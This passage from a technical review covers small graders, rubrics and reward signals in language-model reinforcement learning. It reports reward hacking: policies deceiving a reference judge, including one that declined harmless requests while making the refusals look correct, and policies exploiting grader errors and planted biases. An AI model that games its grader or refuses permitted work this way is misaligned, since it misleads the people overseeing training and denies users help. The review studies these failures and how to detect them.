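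Non-reasoning graders failed at every size. Most policies eventually received the highest possible score from their grader, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell sharply. With a larger grader, the peak was higher and the decline came later, but even the 14B grader did not prevent the decline. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that grader, and none prevented it. An extra six to twelve billion parameters in the grader therefore produced a better policy only if the developer stopped training before the decline.

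Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning graders behaved very differently. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and stayed high. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge. Across 100 outputs they inspected, one policy consistently declined harmless requests and added text that made declining look correct. The reference judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

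The same outputs also got high scores from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The policy, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers. That placed it above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. A trick learned against a 4B grader worked on two far more capable models. Some of the early improvement may have been real, but the reference judge's final scores are not evidence of good answers.

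Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict any of these results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Grader | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
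| 8B, reasoning, trained by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Stayed high, with deceptive outputs |
| 8B, reasoning, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Stayed high, with deceptive outputs |

The two 4B reasoning graders differ by less than a point, yet they produced opposite outcomes. The difference between them was that only one had learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. That grader may have picked up the judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so answers that got undeserved high scores from the grader would tend to get them from the judge too. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

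Size and the amount of reasoning still mattered among these graders. A 1.7B reasoning grader still led to a decline, though a milder one than a non-reasoning grader of the same size. An 8B grader that reasoned for 43 tokens on average led to more severe reward hacking than one that reasoned for 200, and both did worse than the version that reasoned for about 980.

### Reading a verdict from a small grader's hidden states

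A small model may represent whether an answer is good even if it can't reliably put that into words. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this possibility to build graders that need less compute. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy on science questions, with its answers graded by rubric.

A grader usually writes whether an answer meets a criterion. Xie and colleagues instead gave a Qwen3 model the question, the answer and one criterion, and read its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at the last token. A linear classifier, called a probe, turned those numbers into a probability that the answer met the criterion. The researchers trained only the probe and left the language model unchanged. Training the probe for the main run's grader took GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, at a cost of about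 $2.43.

GPT-4o also scored the final policies on 100 new questions. The fixed-test column gives macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria.

| Grader | Fixed test | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
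| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The policy more than doubled its score with a grader about a seventh of its size. It scored highest with the 1.7B probe, at 0.643, compared with 0.594 with the 8B grader that wrote its verdicts. This is weak evidence that the probe is better, because the intervals overlap widely and each grader had only one training run, but the probe was probably about as useful. It also needed far less computation for grading, 2.3 hours compared with 25. Total training time fell by much less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because many grades were computed at once and the rest of training took as long with either grader.

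The decline from the 1.7B probe to the 8B probe is more surprising, because the 8B probe does better on the fixed test. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from late in each run. The 8B probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so a difference of a few ten-thousandths can become a full-sized advantage. If such differences are mostly noise, the policy trains on noise. The problem may be how the researchers fitted the probe rather than the larger model itself, since a fixed test that only counts verdicts as right or wrong does not reveal scores bunched near 1.

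### What a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test measures how often a grader is right about answers collected beforehand, but training depends on which of the policy's own answers the grader gets wrong, and whether it grades them too high or too low. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the reference judge. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative.

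Their theory explains why some errors matter less than others. In its simplest form, the push that training gives an answer is

$$\text{push} = \text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

If the grader scores a bad answer too high but still below the average, training pushes it down anyway. If the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong score for it has little effect over a limited period of training. (Over a long run it can still matter, as in the earlier example where a kind of wrong answer that began at 0.1% eventually took over.)

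Some grading errors can even help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training pushes the policy toward each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With accurate grading, the excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre one gets 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as much. The policy can then concentrate on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The mediocre answer then gets a slightly negative push and the excellent one gets 0.020, so the policy reaches the excellent answer sooner than it would with accurate grading.

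This version of the theory covers a single prompt and assumes that reinforcing one answer does not affect the others, which is untrue of real networks. Still, Shang and colleagues used it to design a modified accuracy score that leaves out errors likely to be harmless. The new score usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but still only weakly.

A grader can also be accurate on the policy's own answers but rarely get a mix of right and wrong ones to distinguish. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two ways of reading rewards from a judge while training a 1.7B policy. Throughout the 100 training steps, one tracked the true accuracy of the policy's changing answers about twice as closely as the other. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect grader would have had nothing to distinguish. The policy trained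 with the better reward was only partly better.

Fixed tests can still be useful, however. In Wang's experiment, graders that better separated right from wrong answers before training generally lost less of their resistance later (rank correlation −0.69). That test used the policies' own answers, whereas Raychev and colleagues tested their graders on stories written by people. A policy's stories may differ from those in ways that affect a grader's accuracy.

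### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Reasoning graders seem harmful in the creative writing experiment and helpful in the one by Liu and colleagues. Differences in how the graders were trained explain part of this disagreement. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders by GRPO on verdicts alone, and when Liu and colleagues tried a similar recipe, those graders failed too. Liu and colleagues' graders that kept reference scores high had first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. This was impossible in the creative writing experiment because its reference judge did not reason.

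The results for answer-only graders are harder to reconcile. These graders held up well for Raychev and colleagues but failed at every size for Liu and colleagues. The length of training may explain some of the difference, since the first experiment ended at about 460 steps and the second ran up to 1,200. By the end of the first experiment, ratings had already fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points in the answer-only runs and 130 in the reasoning runs. The training algorithms and tasks also differed, and a way of deceiving the grader that works for general requests may not work for stories.

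In both experiments, policies scored best when their graders worked most like the reference judge. An answer-only judge gave higher scores to policies trained by answer-only graders, and a reasoning judge gave higher scores to policies trained by graders that imitated its reasoning. This resemblance could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of reasoning. Having both kinds of judge and human readers score the same policies would test this.

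The hidden-state experiment compares two ways of getting a judgment out of a model, and it suggests that the choice between them can matter as much as a difference of several billion parameters. It does not settle the question, because neither grader reasoned, and the prompt for written verdicts called for only a 0 or 1.

The findings on size conflict less. Among graders from the same model family that graded the same way, larger ones usually trained a better policy or delayed its decline. The exceptions are the 14B reasoning grader for stories and the 4B and 8B probes. But the graders in all three main studies were trained on verdicts from a more capable model (a 32B judge, gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4o), so when a 0.6B grader improves a 4B policy in these studies, it is passing on some of the larger model's judgment. This shows that a small model can apply that judgment with little compute, but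 not how well it could train a policy without learning from a larger model.

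## When the grader is the stronger model, what still limits the policy?

Developers who want a cheap, capable model often grade it with a much larger one. A strong grader makes fewer mistakes and is harder to exploit, which reduces many of the problems described so far. But it only scores answers that the policy wrote. If the policy never writes a good answer, or the grader gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score, the grader's ability does little to improve the policy.

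### Prompts on which every answer fails

Suppose a policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a perfect grader scores them in groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. When that happens, all the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. In groups of 16, the chance that every attempt fails falls to 44%.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a 27B grader to train a 1.7B policy. Before training, the policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 problems, or about 15%.

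Problems that are too easy waste attempts in the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which a model judge scored 70% of the prompts and programs checked the answers to the other 30%. The training software discarded groups in which all 16 answers earned the same reward. That removed 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups but none of the judge-scored ones, so the judge's share of the remaining groups was closer to 80%. The model almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the checkable problems.

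A badly written rubric can make every answer fail even if the grader applies it correctly. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model make vague questions more specific. A question about safe testosterone levels in men became one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The rubric demanded the guideline's exact figure, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. When the rewriting model instead built a scenario around facts from strong models' answers, 10 of 13 criteria separated good answers from bad. The researchers also kept only questions with a starting pass rate of 20% to 50%. The trained policy scored 76.5 on a set of hard prompts with that filter and 69.7 without it.

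A strong grader can make a group of wrong answers useful for training by judging how far each attempt got. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested this on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The grader estimated where the first error occurred, and a wrong solution earned half the fraction of its steps that came before the error. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step 7 earns 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3, while one that first goes wrong at step 3 earns 0.1. Between 42% and 51% of groups contained no right answer, and these could now contribute to training. The policy rose from 72.2% to 75.7% on MATH-500 with this partial credit, and to 75.3% with an answer key that gave only 0 or 1. The 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.3 to +2.1 points), so there is no clear sign that the policy learned more from partial credit.

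### Scores too close together

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt. Listed from best to worst, the answers score 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 with grader A, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 with grader B. Grader A ranks all six pairs correctly, while grader B gets one pair wrong. But the best answer exceeds the group's average by only 0.015 with grader A, compared with 0.425 with grader B. An algorithm that uses these differences directly therefore pushes the policy toward the best answer about 28 times as hard with grader B, even though grader B is less accurate.

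Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop a theory of this effect. Their central quantity is the **reward variance**, the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's answers and their mean. In the example it is about 0.0001 for grader A and 0.09 for grader B. They prove that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

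$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to improvement in both true quality and the grader's score. It is only a lower bound on the time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

They also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate grader and quickly from one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Learning from the inaccurate grader is quick if it scores one excellent answer much higher than all the others and the policy writes that answer reasonably often. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

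To test the theory on a real model, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy and used a high-quality reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on that model's preferences. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which ranked answers identically but gave them more similar scores. The table shows two of the five weaker reward models.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
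|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed true reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a trained reward model worked better than even the uncompressed true reward. But with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with the trained models and could decline. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of the two predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

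The main experiments used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would stretch grader A's scores to about the same spread as grader B's. It would also magnify any noise in grader A's scores, as may have happened with the 8B probe described earlier. In one run, Raj and colleagues prevented this by keeping the divisor at 0.05 or above. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.001, this minimum makes the updates about 50 times smaller.

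The best grader also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one grader rewards only the first while another rewards only the second. A policy that writes the first answer in 10% of attempts and the second in one attempt in a million has a reward variance of 0.09 with the first grader and 0.000001 with the second. If those probabilities were swapped, the second grader would be better for training. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When they trained several policies with four public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest improvement differed between policies. A strong grader that gives high scores only to expert answers may therefore be a poor match for a weak policy, which almost never writes them.

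Coarse verdicts can also give several answers the same score. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, 15 of the 28 pairs of answers are tied. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rubric graders that marked each criterion true or false with graders that rated it from 0 to 10. They trained policies of 1.5B and 1.7B parameters on medical and scientific questions, and ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a 3B grader, ratings led to the better policy in only three of eight. Finer scores probably help only if the grader is good enough for small differences in score to reflect real differences in quality. Most of the gains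 were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589.

Another solution is to make the grader choose between answers. Raj and colleagues arranged the 16 answers to a prompt in a ring and had the judge compare each with its neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second, so a preference for either position cancelled out. The judge had to name a better answer every time, and no group had to be discarded for lack of differences. But a forced choice creates a difference even between two equally good answers, so more of the signal may be noise once the policy's answers become similar in quality.

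### Behaviour beyond the policy's capacity

The policy may be unable to learn some behaviour, however accurately the grader rewards it. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and the policy gets each step right 95% of the time. It then solves the problem in 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of attempts. If a network of this size can get at most 97% of steps right, its success rate can't exceed 22%. A larger network that reaches 99% per step would succeed 61% of the time with the same grader.

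This limit is hard to observe in reinforcement learning, because a policy that stops improving may have too few successful attempts to learn from. Imitation provides clearer evidence, since a strong teacher can supply as many correct solutions as the student needs. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports results for students of different sizes trained on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. It compares training on long, reflective solutions with training on short ones, both from 32B teachers, and training on a 72B teacher's solutions with training on a 3B teacher's. Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

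| Qwen2.5 student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher, while the largest learned more from long solutions and the large teacher. The evidence is stronger for solution length than for teacher size, which made almost no difference for the 1.5B and 3B students. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer can raise the average by more than half a point. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites two other studies with similar findings. In one, small students got much worse after training on even a little data with long solutions, and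 in the other they didn't always gain from the strongest teacher.

Parameter count is only part of the explanation. A 1.5B student specialized in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general one of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack relevant knowledge. Training the 3B student on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

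Grading avoids part of this problem because training only reinforces text the policy could already write, so a small policy never has to copy a style of reasoning it can't follow. But a grade can't supply a method the policy never tries, whereas a teacher's solution can. A developer whose policy fails every attempt at a kind of problem may therefore do better to start with imitation, using solutions simple enough for the policy to learn, and switch to grading once some attempts succeed.

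### How soon a stronger grader stops helping

*QUBRIC* trained a 32B policy with three graders that applied the same rubrics. The first two columns come from Arena-Hard, the benchmark of difficult and creative requests, and the third comes from a test of legal work.

| Grader | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
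| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training with each of the three graders improved the policy, and their results differed by at most two points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the final answers, which might have favoured the policy it had trained, but that policy didn't come first on any test. The rubrics may explain why the choice of grader mattered so little. Strong models had already specified what a good answer should contain, so the grader mostly had to check whether each answer contained it.

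*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* contains a similar result for smaller models. When graders gave their verdict before explaining it, a 1.7B policy trained with a 3B grader and one trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored within 0.01 of each other on all four tests.

A grader that is stronger than the policy can still be too weak. In *RANGER*, Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to gather evidence by moving through a graph of linked facts, and a language model judged whether the evidence supported the answer. With an 8B grader, the trained network did worse than an ordinary search algorithm that needed no training. With a 24B grader, it did slightly better than the algorithm, 0.697 to 0.673, and a 128B grader added very little. The test had only 150 questions, so the lead over the search algorithm was three or four questions.

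*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) used the judge differently, to pick out the part of a successful attempt that might have made the difference. The software then restarted the task from just before and just after that part, and compared how often the 4B policy succeeded. Averaged over three tasks, the policy scored 62.8 with a 9B judge, 64.4 with GPT-5.4 mini and 62.4 with the full GPT-5.4, compared with 59.7 when the software chose the part at random. The full GPT-5.4 didn't produce the best policy on any task. But the reward came from the outcomes of the restarted attempts, so these results reflect which parts the judge chose, not how accurately it grades.

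Comparing a grader with an answer key shows how much a better grader could help. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the 1.7B policy trained on the full set of problems reached 76.8% on MATH-500 with the 27B grader, which saw no reference answers, 76.9% with the answer key, and 72.8% with random rewards. A perfect judge of final answers would therefore have added almost nothing in this run. The answer key had a small lead on the harder problems, 75.3% to 74.1%, though this could be chance. The grader was overconfident on those problems, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were.

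The researchers acknowledge that the grader is about 16 times the size of the policy, so they can't rule out that much of the benefit comes from a strong grader teaching a weak policy. The same grader might help much less with a policy close to its own ability, whose mistakes would be harder to detect. Raychev and colleagues' results on short stories show that the returns from a larger grader don't always diminish quickly, since a 4B policy improved substantially when its answer-only grader grew from 8B to 14B. Those graders judged overall quality without a rubric, so their own judgment could contribute more.

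### Can the policy pass a stronger grader?

A policy can in principle outperform a stronger model that grades it, because the result of selection depends on the grader's error rates, not on how often the grader could solve the problem itself. A stronger grader raises the score the policy has to beat, but it may also be better at recognizing right answers.

A policy could most plausibly outperform a stronger grader on a narrow task where checking is much easier than doing. In *RANGER*, for example, the network had to find facts in a graph of more than 71,000 nodes, while the grader only had to read the facts it collected. The network can do nothing else, but it might become better at this search than the language model that graded it. Mikhaylov and colleagues compared it with search algorithms and with a network trained on a simpler reward, but not with the grader doing the same search. The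 other experiments with strong graders also mainly compare a trained policy with its starting point or with other policies, so they don't settle whether a policy can outperform its grader.

### Preferences the policy picks up

A policy can learn a grader's preferences along with its standards, but only preferences that affect how answers to the same prompt compare. In *QUBRIC*'s check of 100 verdicts against human judgments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 18 answers and wrongly accepted 1, while DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 and wrongly rejected none. GRPO cancels out strictness that applies equally to every answer, but not a preference for length. As the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave longer answers higher rewards, and more of the trained policy's answers reached the length limit.

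Longer answers alone don't prove that a policy has inherited a preference from its grader. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens with the 27B grader and to 1,049 with the answer key, which doesn't reward style. The policy had apparently learned that longer reasoning produced more right answers.

Raj and colleagues report stronger evidence, although their judge was about the same size as the policy. Training on its verdicts raised the policy's programming score by 13.2 points and its score on a broad knowledge test by 8.8. It also made the policy wordier on tasks that called for a short phrase copied from a passage. If the expected answer is "1932" and the policy writes "It was built in 1932", only one of five words matches, and the standard overlap score (F1) falls from 1 to 0.33. The policy's scores on these tasks fell by 24 to 38 points,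 even though its answers contained the right phrase about as often as before.

Moving the policy's weights further in the direction of training made these scores fall further, so the change in style came with the training itself. The researchers largely reversed it by having the policy write answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions and training it to match the token probabilities of the model from before training on the judge's grades. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks and kept many of the gains, although some other scores fell.

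A policy can also lose a habit because nothing rewards it, rather than because the grader prefers something else. After training with the judge, the share of answers in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the policy had to translate into English, but an earlier version of the model had a similar problem after training only on automatic checks. On questions about passages in Indian languages, its share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because none of the checks required the language the user had asked for. A more capable grader prevents this kind of loss only if its instructions cover the habit.

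## Do rubrics raise the ceiling?

A rubric splits grading into two steps. Before training, an expert or a strong model lists what a good answer to each prompt should contain. A weaker grader then only has to check each answer against that list. If the checking is easy enough, the policy could learn standards that the grader would not have applied by itself.

### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* gives the usual formula:

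$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. One prompt in the paper's medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Three of the rubric's criteria are recommending about 150 units (weight 5), explaining why the first correction is only partial (weight 4), and showing the calculation (weight 3).

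| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose and the explanation | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Gives the explanation and the calculation, but no dose | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Gives only the dose | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |

The answer with no dose scores higher than the one that gives only the correct dose, even though the question asked for the dose. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others, unless that criterion outweighs all the others combined.

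The grader can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, this worked better than the weighted sum, and the results below come from the single-score method.

### Gains over plain scoring

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested it on 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

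| What the grader saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points. Even so, grading with that rubric worked about as well as grading with the reference answer itself, and far better than grading with neither.

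The choice of model to write the rubrics had a fairly small effect on the score. Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, those by a 72B Qwen model to 32.7, and those by a 7B Qwen model to 31.9. With rubrics by GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 32.7, nearly nine points more than when GPT-4o-mini graded without a rubric. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from setting the criteria before grading rather than from the knowledge of a stronger rubric writer.

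Rubrics also helped small graders, though unevenly. In a separate test, a policy trained with a 7B grader scored 22.0 without rubrics and 26.7 with them, compared with 25.3 for a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and no rubrics. With a 14B grader, rubrics added only 0.1 points. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also scored the finished policies, so some of the measured gains could reflect its grading errors.

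*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) provides better evidence that a rubric can lift a policy above its grader's level. The policy, a 30B-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote research plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Other models had extracted the research goals and rubrics from published papers. The grader therefore had a list of what a successful project had needed, while the policy had only the goal.

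Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours in total comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained policy's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. Since the original model was also the grader, the policy had become better at the task than its grader. The rubrics made a large difference in a smaller version of the experiment, where a 4B policy satisfied 29.7% of criteria with the full method and 20.9% when the grader had only general guidelines.

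The experts found the trained policy's plans less feasible, preferring them on that measure in only 36% of comparisons. The grader also became unreliable as training continued. Its scores kept rising, but the scores given by a stronger model stopped keeping pace after about step 120. Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100.

### When the grader misreads the criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons a policy can earn a high rubric score with a poor answer. The grader may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or the rubric may omit something important.

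The researchers measured the grader's mistakes against a panel of three reference judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first compared candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from an untrained 7B model, and chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

| Grader and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
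|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the false positive and false negative rates used earlier. If 30% of the medical criteria were really met (an assumed figure), GPT-4o-mini would accept 10.3 of every 70 unmet criteria, or 15%, and reject 6.8 of every 30 met ones, or 23%.

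The researchers then trained a 7B policy with each grader in each subject. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The **exploitation rate** is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,n\,x}{\sum w\,n}$$

For each criterion, *w* is its weight, *n* is 1 if the credit is new, and *x* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects the last two, the rate is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because one dissenting judge is enough to keep a credit from counting as rejected.

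With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine was similar for larger policies, at about 25 points with both 14B and 32B parameters.

The rate can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't finding more tricks. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early on and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. But the medical policy also got worse on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 did the scoring. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Each setting had one training run.

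*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same pattern with an 8B policy and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the grader climbed to 72%.

### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

The researchers had a model describe why the grader had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

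- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36%). The rubric asks for two things, such as a dose and a schedule, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only one.
- **Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it** (35%). The grader infers a required claim from the context, or accepts a recommendation without the required reason for it.
- **Imprecise matching** (29%). The grader accepts a related concept, or any discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

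The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A stronger grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, so a policy that learns to exploit one grader may well exploit another.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) directly tested whether graders give credit only when an answer contains the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ by region, yet the grader gives it full credit.

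In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion and leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to whether the graders gave credit.

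It is hard to tell which of these natural errors a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a testbed that adds a known bias. One judge scores the answer by rubric, and another adds a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Keeping the two scores separate shows when the policy starts to pursue the bonus.

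A 4B policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a feature sooner if answers with that feature tended to be good early in training, presumably because training on real quality also made the feature more common. A rigid format spread more slowly than the other features once the policy had found it. When asked for that format, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

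### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three expensive judges on every criterion throughout training is often impractical. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper signal, the **self-internalization gap**, which uses only the policy and the rubrics.

The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

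$$\Delta = \text{average of}\,\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without being shown the rubric, what it would write with the rubric in view.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the grader's reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. Across the three policy sizes, using the gap to decide when to stop would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points,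 so the gap is a reliable signal here, but the benefit of using it is modest.

The same measurements show how much of a rubric's content the policy doesn't learn in training. The panel gave the untrained 7B model a score of 0.75 on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt. After training with the weak grader, the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a rubric often contains facts that the policy doesn't know.

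The gap also doesn't show whether the rubric has the right criteria, because it only measures how close the policy is to meeting them.

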